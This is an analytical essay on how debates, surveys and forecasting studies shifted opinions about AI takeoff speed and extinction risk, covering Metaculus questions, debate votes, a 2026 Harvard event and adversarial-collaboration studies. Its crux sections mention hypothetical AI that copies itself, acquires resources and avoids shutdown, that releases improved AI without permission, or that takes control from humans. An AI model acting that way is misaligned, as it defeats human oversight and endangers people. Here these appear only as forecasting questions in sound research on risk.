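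Computing power is therefore one candidate for the slow bottleneck that Byrnes asks for. Another is the need to automate physical industries first, which is part of the slow view that Cotra described. Both would slow a takeoff that relied on more hardware. But Byrnes expects a new method, and if it made existing hardware far more productive, neither bottleneck would slow takeoff much.

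## Polls taken before and after debates

Several records show how the dispute affected readers and audiences. Forum comments, a small survey and a long-running forecasting question concern takeoff itself, while audiences at live events gave their views on who would gain control in an intelligence explosion, or on whether AI might destroy humanity.

### Readers in 2019

In April 2019, a LessWrong user called SoerenMind asked where the rebuttals to Christiano's essay and the AI Impacts article were. SoerenMind called both pieces forceful and saw the lack of a long reply as a reason to give less weight to the fact that some well-informed people still expected a fast takeoff.

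Another commenter similarly said they basically believed the arguments for gradual progress but had not fully moved to that view, because many others still expected a fast takeoff. Most of their work already assumed gradual progress, since they had no model of their own that predicted a fast takeoff. Their own reasoning therefore favored gradual progress more strongly than their all-things-considered view did, meaning the forecast they held after giving weight to what other informed people believe. If a poll had simply asked for their view, they could have answered with either one.

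Silence is evidence that no good reply exists only if silence is more likely when there is none. For example, a reader might think there is a 50% chance that proponents of fast takeoff have no good reply, and that the probability of 14 months of silence is 90% if they have none and 60% if they have one. Silence is then 1.5 times as likely if they have no good reply, so the reader should move from 50% to 60%. Bensinger's explanation that MIRI's researchers were too busy to write makes silence more likely even if they had a good reply, so the reader should move less.

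In the same discussion, Gloor (2019) tentatively defended fast takeoff in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, using an argument about an AI choosing what to read. Gloor saw a related risk and, not knowing whether committed proponents would use the same arguments, asked readers who found the defense unconvincing not to move much further against fast takeoff.

Around 2021, a LessWrong commenter thought that gradual takeoff had gone from a minority to a majority position on the forum, though not an overwhelming one, and gave Christiano most of the credit. The commenter was objecting to another writer's statement that machine learning researchers later "overturned" Yudkowsky's picture of a single self-improving AI, because the word implied a consensus. The writer agreed to soften it and said the commenter's impression was roughly right.

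Neither of them had firm numbers. The commenter remembered a thread in which readers had entered predictions about AI but could not find it. The writer knew of a survey of people allowed to post on the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for researchers, but the group behind it had not published an analysis. Two people's impressions are weak evidence about a whole forum. The commenter also did not know whether alignment researchers had changed their views in the same way.

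### The 2021 reader survey

Yudkowsky's long reply to Christiano came out in November 2021. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Rafael Harth ran a survey in the comments below the reply, asking readers to rate their views before and after reading the conversation on a scale from 1 (strongly agreeing with Christiano) to 9 (strongly agreeing with Yudkowsky). Among 35 responses, the mean rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7.

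Readers moved toward Yudkowsky, though one commenter suspected the shift was toward Christiano because a sentence introducing the results reversed the ends of the scale. The survey form itself had 1 for Christiano, so the mistake was only in that sentence.

The median overstates the change. The mean rose by 0.86 among 35 people, a total of 30 scale points, which is the same as if 15 readers had moved two points each and the other 20 had not moved. The scale also measures agreement with a person rather than the probability of an event, so a move from 5 to 7 does not show how much a reader's estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff changed.

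Harth's respondents were an unusual group who had read the third post in a series of conversations hosted by MIRI, looked through the comments and followed a link. Before reading, their average view was slightly on Yudkowsky's side of the midpoint, which fits poorly with the impression that most of LessWrong had come to favor gradual takeoff. Either that impression was wrong or people who read MIRI's conversations to the end differed from the forum as a whole.

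The "before" answers are also doubtful. The survey was below the conversation, so many respondents probably gave both answers after reading it. People who had just found an argument persuasive may have remembered being more skeptical than they were, which would exaggerate the change. Others may have understated the change to seem consistent.

The conversation was also one-sided. One reader had expected opinions to polarize, with the average hardly moving or moving slightly toward Christiano. Another asked why anyone would move toward Christiano, who had made almost no arguments in it. Yudkowsky had made many, and by the time Christiano joined, the two were mainly trying to find something to bet on. The survey therefore tested the effect of a long case from one side. Christiano's own case had been available for more than three years, so some of the movement may have been a delayed correction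 by readers who had moved toward gradual progress because it had gone unanswered, and who had a reason to move back once a reply existed.

Comments on the survey show that people reacted differently to the same text. One respondent found it so confusing that they hardly changed their view. Another reader understood Yudkowsky's position much better afterwards and mentioned his points about how often AI progress surprises people and how regulation could keep that progress from showing up in economic statistics. A third already knew several of his examples, because chimpanzees and nuclear weapons appear in Christiano's essay. A fourth barely changed their view and thought Yudkowsky was avoiding bets and making his theory impossible to test.

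One commenter, who sided more with Yudkowsky than with Christiano, thought the reply should have moved their own model toward Yudkowsky. But they thought it should have moved their all-things-considered view away from him, because they had expected a stronger case. Their answer to Harth's question could therefore have gone up or down, depending on which view they reported. After learning from the results that other readers had moved toward Yudkowsky, the commenter thought it more likely that their disappointment reflected their own particular doubts.

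### The output-doubling question on Metaculus

The longest numerical record of views on takeoff is Metaculus' question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). The forecasting site opened it on March 29, 2018, about a month after Christiano proposed the test it uses. A higher probability means forecasters are more confident in a gradual takeoff.

| When | Chance that a 4-year doubling comes first | Range shown | Forecasters |
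|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2021 debate | About 73% | Not given | Not given |
| 2022 | 69% | Not given | Not given |
| December 2024 | 57% | 43–67% | 221 |
| April 2025 | 57% | 40–65% | 221 |
| October 2025 | 57% | Not given | 222 |

The first figure adds back the fall of about 4 points reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The blog interpreted the fall as a sign that Yudkowsky had persuaded some people, and judged that Christiano had won in absolute terms while Yudkowsky had won on the direction of change. Harth's survey also found a shift toward Yudkowsky, but its respondents ended up on his side of the scale.

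A fall of 4 points is small. A single consistent forecaster would go from 73% to 69% after seeing evidence about 1.2 times as probable under a sudden takeoff as under a gradual one. The fall also cannot be attributed to the debate, because the debate was spread over several posts and chat logs, forecasters could see other AI news during those months, and the published figure does not show whether the same people changed their answers or new people joined. The forecast then fell by another 12 points between 2022 and December 2024.

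Even a forecaster who responded to the debate may have been persuaded only by Yudkowsky's point about regulation, without changing their mind about AI. At least one reader took away the point about regulation.

The steady 57% since December 2024 is also hard to interpret. The number of forecasters rose by only one in ten months, so the figure may have stayed the same because few people were paying attention to the question.

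It is also unclear what the 57% means. In October 2025, 92 forecasters gave a 43% chance on a broader question, WilliamKiely's (2020) *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, which covers any such doubling before 2050. The original question is scheduled to resolve on January 1, 2050. If "yes" requires a 4-year doubling by then, nobody can consistently give it a higher probability than the broader question. The two groups of forecasters may disagree, or many people may be treating the original question as conditional: if output ever doubles in a single year, will a 4-year doubling come first? The conditional version is a cleaner measure of views on takeoff because it leaves out the chance that no economic explosion happens by 2050.

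Metaculus users gave similar answers when the intervals were longer. In September 2025, 45 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) gave a 61% chance. Christiano had made this prediction alongside the original one. The small difference between the two forecasts suggests that the exact intervals do not matter much to forecasters.

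### Why output is a poor measure of takeoff

Yudkowsky thinks the economy would give no warning of a sudden catastrophe. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thinks the world could end while regulators are still keeping self-driving cars from ordinary buyers. His scenario also creates a scoring problem, because someone who cares about their record on a forecasting site gains nothing from correctly predicting an event that leaves nobody to check the answer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to sudden catastrophe without an earlier 4-year doubling, and an 80% chance to the 4-year doubling coming first if no such catastrophe occurs. Their honest forecast that the 4-year doubling comes first is 56%, but they would get the best expected score by entering 80%.

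The answer "no" also covers very different futures. One defender of the gradual view put the chance of a 1-year doubling without an earlier 4-year doubling at about 30%, but the chance of the stranger world that Yudkowsky describes at only 10% to 20%. If people like this lowered their forecasts, they might expect a somewhat more abrupt boom rather than a superintelligence appearing without warning.

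Economic statistics can also lag behind events. Companies need time to build factories and replace competitors after AI becomes capable enough to speed up growth, and a government might keep its best systems out of the market. AI might also help a faction win political or military control before it transforms the economy. One critic of the measure cited European rule over most of the Americas by 1700 as a precedent, since it came before the Industrial Revolution and before world growth had clearly accelerated.

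Another participant answered that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with about 0.14% over the previous five centuries, and even the lower rate was fast by earlier historical standards. The critic accepted that the example was weaker support than they had thought, but still held that output was a poor measure. The argument clearly changed the critic's view of a historical example, but not a forecast of takeoff.

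The way economists add up goods causes another difficulty. Suppose AI makes half of everything people buy 10 times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. A basket that used to cost $100 now costs $55, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket still costs just over $50 and the money buys about twice as much. The second AI may be far more capable, but measured output hardly differs because the half whose price didn't change makes up most of the cost.

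Recent forecasts confirm that people can expect rapid AI progress without expecting rapid economic growth. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual US economic growth of only 2.5%, which would double output in 28 years. In October 2025, 174 forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave only a 58% chance that world output would grow by at least 30% in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI.

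In October 2026, Metaculus showed a forecast of 28.1 months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, with a range of 8.45 to 117 months and 357 forecasters. This duration is much closer to what people usually mean by takeoff speed than economic measures are. But a single reading can't show whether an argument changed anyone's views.

The site's forecasts also don't fit together as one person's beliefs would. Forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027, and adding the forecast gap of 28 months gives January 2030. But they expected the first fully general AI in November 2030, about ten months later. Adding medians is only a rough check, but it suggests that the 357 people who forecast the gap expected faster progress than the 1,900 or so who forecast the arrival of general AI. If more people from the larger group forecast the gap, the median might change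 even if nobody changed their mind.

### Votes at Jane Street and the Munk Debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first mover in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions did. This motion is about how concentrated power would become, which is related to takeoff speed because a very fast takeoff would give competitors little time to catch up. But someone could expect a fast takeoff in which many groups advance together.

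*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* reproduces Hanson's count, in which Yudkowsky's side led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and trailed by 32 to 33 afterwards. Its share of the votes fell from 53% to 49%. But 20 fewer people voted for either side the second time, so the shift could have happened without anyone switching sides, if 13 of Yudkowsky's supporters and 7 of Hanson's stopped voting. One commenter noted that the missing votes were described in the recording of the event as an increase in undecided people, which would mean the debate mostly made people less sure.

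Hanson didn't read much into the win, because he thought contrarians usually win such debates. He had also gained votes against the economist Bryan Caplan, where the count against him went from 42–10 to 25–20. Listeners also suggested other influences on the vote. Hanson was much louder than his opponent on the recording, perhaps because of where the microphones were, although the audience in the room may not have noticed a difference. One listener had needed at least 20 hours to read the pair's earlier written debate, so 90 minutes seems a short time to judge their arguments.

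The Munk Debate held in Canada on June 22, 2023, measured support for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a 3% swing against the motion. One viewer reported a larger drop in support, from 67% to 61%. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email, and it is unclear how many people answered.

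Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. The true share could have been higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Suppose each side had persuaded 10% of the other's supporters. Support for the motion would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%, close to the official swing, because the side with more supporters had more to lose. A tenth of the audience would have changed their minds, even though the two teams were equally persuasive. Before the debate, 92% of the audience had said they were willing to change their minds, but the published totals can't be used to work out how many did.

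### The Harvard event

The organizers of a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026 avoided this problem by matching each person's answers. The talk was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares, by then MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered in advance, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

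*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured views on risk and did not ask about takeoff. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys in a way that could be matched.

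On average, these 89 people raised their estimates from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger, at about 20 points.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
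| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before and moved up.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. They considered only the 35 people who moved, and compared the hypothesis that each had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, the proportion observed, with the hypothesis that up and down were equally likely. The ratio is (29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 divided by (1/2)^35. It overstates the evidence for the first hypothesis, because Kestin and Soares chose its proportion after seeing the data. Averaging over every possible proportion, with all treated as equally likely beforehand, gives a ratio of about 590 to 1. That is still strong evidence that people tended to move up, but it doesn't show why.

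Familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event, so the difference between newcomers and experts did not arise simply because newcomers started lower. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, including the idea that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The experts may also have already heard the main arguments and taken them into account.

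Ten self-described experts are too few to decide between these explanations. If experts were as likely to move up as people who knew a great deal (22%), there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. If they were as likely to move up as people who knew a little (60%), the chance would be about 1 in 10,000. So the experts clearly responded differently from people who knew a little, but perhaps not from people who knew a great deal. The experts' average fall of 4 points came from only two people, and two moves of 20 points each, from one middle range to the next, would be enough to produce it.

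Both people on stage wrote the paper, and one of them was promoting a book that argues for the conclusion the audience moved toward. The answers were anonymous, but attendees may still have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of about 50% before the event, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The talk may have affected how expert attendees felt, since they rated their familiarity only afterward. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and did not survey the audience again later to see whether the change lasted.

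## Structured argument between skeptical and concerned forecasters

Attendees at the Harvard event heard about an hour of argument, but the Forecasting Research Institute has twice had forecasters argue about AI for weeks or months and recorded how their forecasts changed. Both studies focused on the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe, not takeoff speed. In the later study, however, participants also gave forecasts about self-improving AI, explosive economic growth and the date when AI will have more power than humans. Those forecasts give some idea of how much their disagreement about risk was related to takeoff.

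### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in AI and other dangers, and superforecasters (generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). They made forecasts alone, then in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organizers offered participants money for persuading others.

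The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the institute's summary on Longterm Wiki.

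Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. But a belief in sudden takeoff could also explain the difference between near and distant forecasts, since someone who holds it should make ordinary forecasts for the years before takeoff and extreme ones for the years after. The proponents' overestimates of other people's worry are better evidence of bias, because a belief in sudden takeoff doesn't explain them.

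Some readers blamed the format instead. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants had hardly encountered arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion was too little when they had a dozen other questions to answer. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he was surprised to meet smart people who thought recent AI advances were mostly hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them. Another participant noticed that team discussions died down as the tournament went on.

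### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these explanations with a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected each to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

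Choosing people this way could bias the result in either direction. The skeptics had already spent months in a tournament with people who worried about AI and had stayed below 1%, so the usual arguments had failed to persuade them. But people chosen for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. The study had no control group that made the same forecasts twice without the discussions, which would have shown how large this effect was.

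Before the discussions started, the skeptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky which argues that AI able to automate scientific research could cause explosive growth this century. For eight weeks, participants made forecasts on a private platform, explained them and replied to each other. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with one member of the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The organizers moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts.

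The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, both far longer than the 90-minute debate at Jane Street. The skeptics had more assigned reading and also chose to spend longer on their forecasts, so a lack of effort doesn't plausibly explain their low estimates.

To check whether the groups understood each other, the organizers afterwards asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave largely the same answers. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. Skeptics could explain why concerned participants thought that AI was progressing fast, that its goals were difficult to control and that companies had reasons to be careless. Skeptics were more likely than concerned participants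 to add that even an unlikely disaster deserves caution if it is bad enough.

This is good evidence that the groups knew each other's main arguments, though the organizers judged the match themselves. A stricter test would have asked outside judges to guess which side had written each summary. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and a person can summarize an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

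### Small changes and their causes

The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

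The gap between the medians therefore shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, about a fifth. Almost all of the change came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six cited responses by governments, the public or prominent people. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and AI risk was suddenly getting serious attention. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a public statement by leading figures in AI.

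The six reductions in individual forecasts total 55 percentage points, and 38 of those came from the three people who cited policy or public reactions. If those three had kept their original forecasts, the group's median would have stayed at 25%.

News and argument can't be separated perfectly as causes of these changes. One of the three, who went from 21% to 18%, had thought harder about regulation, which their original model had left out. A conversation with a skeptic could have prompted that, since several skeptics argued that people would react to danger. Among the other three, one put more weight on AI taking over without making humans extinct, partly because of discussions on the forum, and lowered their forecast of catastrophe from 65% to 55%. Another found that *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly to other human species than the forecaster had believed, and the last gave no reason.

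Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one left theirs unchanged and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' average forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while their median rose. One skeptic raised an estimate after discussing whether AIs with very different goals would all seek power, and later lowered it because regulation seemed likely to slow the technology down. Another doubled their forecast after seeing that most people's were higher, but still finished below their initial forecast.

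One of these revisions came close to being about takeoff. A skeptic raised their probability of catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.12%, citing uncertainty about how quickly new developments might come and whether AI might itself help develop new ways of thinking. This skeptic also thought AI might become too useful for people to restrict. The group's median would not have risen without this revision, but the revision was tiny, equivalent to seeing evidence 1.2 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

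### How the study scored a crux

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. A crux is useful if one of its possible answers would substantially change someone's forecast and that answer is reasonably likely. Most skeptics would be alarmed if AI killed large numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, for example, but they thought this so unlikely that they expected to learn little from a question about it.

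To illustrate a good crux for one person, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned participant who gives catastrophe a 25% chance. The participant thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and would lower their forecast to 6.2% if it happened or raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The numbers are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. The participant expects their forecast to change, but the average expected change is zero.

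The score measures how much information they expect to gain. When a forecast moves from *p* to *q*, the information gained is *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). With natural logarithms, this is about 0.123 for the fall to 6.2% and 0.006 for the rise to 29.7%. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives an expected gain of 0.029. The same person would expect to gain 0.562 from an infallible oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen. The crux therefore provides about 5% as much expected information as the oracle.

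The median concerned participant's own best crux scored 5.3% on this scale, and the median skeptic's scored 9.5%. Comparing each person with their own maximum matters because someone who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect to move far.

A crux can inform one person without bringing two people closer together, so the organizers scored these two effects separately. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant 25%.

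One pair, Blake and Yael (both aliases), shows how the calculation works. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap between them would grow to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The organizers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that METR would find the abilities. On their logarithmic measure, learning the answer should close about 5% of the gap on average, or a little over one percentage point.

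Even this small agreement would come mostly from concerned participants becoming less worried if several years passed without the dangerous abilities. Few skeptics expected to see anything that would alarm them.

For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to give AI extinction at least a 5% chance. For concerned participants, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. The five include Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah, who all took part in the takeoff dispute. If three of the five did halve their estimates, the median concerned participant's own estimate would drop to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change.

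This probably isn't simple deference, because if researchers whose judgment you trust become much less worried, they have probably learned something that would persuade you too. But an essay that persuaded Christiano or Soares might also lower the concerned group's forecasts without changing the skeptics'.

Participants were also unreliable at predicting their own future views. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several who changed their forecasts cited policy news as the reason. More thought could also reverse an answer. In a 10-minute exercise, the median concerned participant expected to raise their forecast to 37% if AI caused two increasingly deadly incidents. After about an hour's work on a similar question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point. With only 11 people in each group, the exact ranking of most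 cruxes is not reliable.

### The cruxes closest to takeoff

Three of the proposed cruxes bear directly on takeoff. The first was a 100-fold drop, within one month, in the computing power needed to match the best result on a major AI benchmark. Both groups tended to read this as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. The second was an AI that, unprompted, writes software that is better than it is at writing AI software, and deploys it without permission. The third was a year before 2070 in which world output grows by more than 15%.

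| Event | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Concerned group's risk forecast, if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk forecast, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold efficiency gain in a month, by 2030 | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| AI writes and releases better AI unasked, by 2030 | 10% | 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| World output grows over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% / 20% | 0.50% / 0.10% |

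Rosenberg and colleagues took these medians separately for each answer, so a row doesn't describe any one person. The medians still show a large disagreement about whether a takeoff is coming. The two groups' forecasts for 15% growth didn't overlap. The lowest forecast in the concerned group was 15%, and the highest among the skeptics was 11.2%.

Christiano's proposed test for a slow takeoff, a 4-year doubling of output, requires average growth of about 19% a year. Apart from a recovery after a slump, it must include at least one year above 15%. A skeptic who gives such a year a 2% chance before 2070 can therefore give the 4-year doubling no more than about a 2% chance by then. These skeptics mostly doubted that there would be an economic takeoff of either kind in the next half-century, much as Cotra suspects many skeptics do, rather than taking Christiano's side in his dispute with Yudkowsky.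 The study brought together people who expected AI to transform the world soon and people who didn't, so it provides little evidence about whether argument can change someone's view on whether takeoff will be gradual or sudden.

The risk forecasts also depend less on takeoff speed than one might expect. A 100-fold efficiency gain in a month would be a huge discontinuity, but it would raise the concerned group's median forecast only to 32%. Perhaps many of these participants already thought AI would be dangerous even if it improved more slowly. This event was still one of the better shared cruxes because nearly everyone agreed that it would be a bad sign.

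Participants disagreed, however, about what fast growth would mean for risk. Ten thought a year of 15% growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned group was also divided, with five expecting more risk and six expecting less.

Two concerned participants, under the aliases Vincent and Stella, drew opposite conclusions from a hypothetical year of 15% growth. Vincent thought that AI able to produce such growth would have a lot in common with AI able to destroy the world, and put the risk at 60% with the growth and 13.9% without it. Stella noticed that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, and so reasoned that the growth would show people had learned to control very powerful AI. Stella put the risk at 1% with the growth and 19.8% without it.

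Suppose both read an essay that raises their probability of explosive growth by 20 percentage points, from 35% to 55% for Vincent and from 52% to 72% for Stella. If nothing else in their reasoning changes, Vincent's risk forecast rises from 30% to about 39%, and Stella's falls from 10% to about 6%. Because their risk forecasts move in opposite directions, a study that recorded only the median risk forecast could miss the essay's effect completely.

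Participants put little weight on more modest economic changes. The median member of each group expected to learn nothing about AI risk from whether US growth averaged at least 4% from 2023 to 2030. Many saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast before.

### From powerful AI to AI in charge

At one participant's suggestion, the organizers also ran a survey about the longer term. They defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans on cognitive tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Both groups were confident it would arrive by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group.

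They disagreed about what would follow. The organizers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

The skeptics expected roughly human-level AI within about 77 years but AI dominance only after four centuries. This gap is the closest the study came to measuring takeoff, and it suggests a transition lasting hundreds of years, which would be slow even on Bostrom's scale. The measure is rough, since an AI could be far more intelligent than people without being in charge of them, and people might decide never to hand over control. The published results also give only one date per person, so readers can't tell whether the discussions changed anyone's answer.

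Rosenberg and colleagues asked three skeptics in follow-up calls what they thought would take so long. Skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to lag behind software and thought AI might run out of useful training data. Two skeptics said they would revise their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sights, sounds and other sensory data as people do. Skeptics also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

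Concerned participants argued that human-level AI would soon lead to far more capable AI, because it could do AI research faster and more cheaply than people. This is the recursive self-improvement argument, which the skeptics had certainly heard. One concerned participant found the delay in fitting AI into the economy the most interesting point the skeptics made. This suggests that an argument about takeoff speed made an impression, but not that it changed a forecast.

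The groups' forecasts were closer when the organizers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes from AI over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

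The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Much of the disagreement in this table is about when AI does great harm, not whether it does. One skeptic said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If an argument convinced such a skeptic to expect a much faster transition, they could raise their forecast for this century a great deal, even if they learned nothing new about how dangerous AI is.

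Stella, one of the concerned participants, gave a different reason why takeoff might matter when asked for the skeptics' best arguments. If progress is smooth, Stella wrote, a misaligned superintelligence would share the world with many AIs almost as capable. Those AIs might have good reasons to stop it from, for example, hacking into military computers, so existential risk might be avoidable by default. Both groups could have used this argument, but it didn't become one of the cruxes that the organizers scored.

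### Slow change and long arguments

Many of these forecasts reflected a more general disagreement about how the world works. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, because new technology takes time to develop, people keep using the old kind, and governments react to threats. Concerned participants looked instead at what happened to other species when more intelligent ones arrived, and doubted that past rates of change were much of a guide to something so new.

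The groups also treated long arguments differently. Skeptics thought several things would all have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while concerned participants tended to think several things would all have to go right for it to survive. If extinction takes six steps, each with a 1 in 3 chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 0.14%. If survival has three requirements, each 90% likely once the earlier ones are met, the risk is about 27%. These probabilities are invented, and none is extreme, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' medians. The result depends heavily on which outcome a person treats as the default. Yudkowsky complained about the same problem in Christiano's essay.

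Skeptics also objected that chains of reasoning often fail in practice. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". For someone who thinks this way, another essay about chimpanzees or nuclear reactions is weak evidence, however well argued. The skeptics said they would respond instead to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Concerned participants were often unmoved by the reply that the long-term future is hard to predict, because it didn't identify a mistake in their reasoning.

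Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that lack of engagement is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. That seems right for these 22 people, but arguments may still affect people who haven't heard them yet. In the Harvard audience, newcomers changed their views much more than self-described experts did.

### Adversarial collaboration in other fields

Small changes are also common when academics work with their opponents. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in the behavioral sciences. Ten (34%) reported a change of belief, seven (24%) reported none and twelve (41%) said it was complicated.

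The 34% may overstate how many scholars changed their own minds, because the survey asked whether "either of you" had shifted. Scholars who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved toward their view. None said that the results fitted the opponent's theory better, and five complained that the opponent hadn't moved far enough. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but become slightly more open-minded.

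By a simple count, the AI forecasters were more flexible than the scholars, since 15 of the 22 changed their number, leaving out the typing error. But that count treats a move from 0.10% to 0.12% as a change, while a scholar might describe it as no change at all. The scholars also gave their accounts afterward, whereas the forecasters recorded their numbers before and after.

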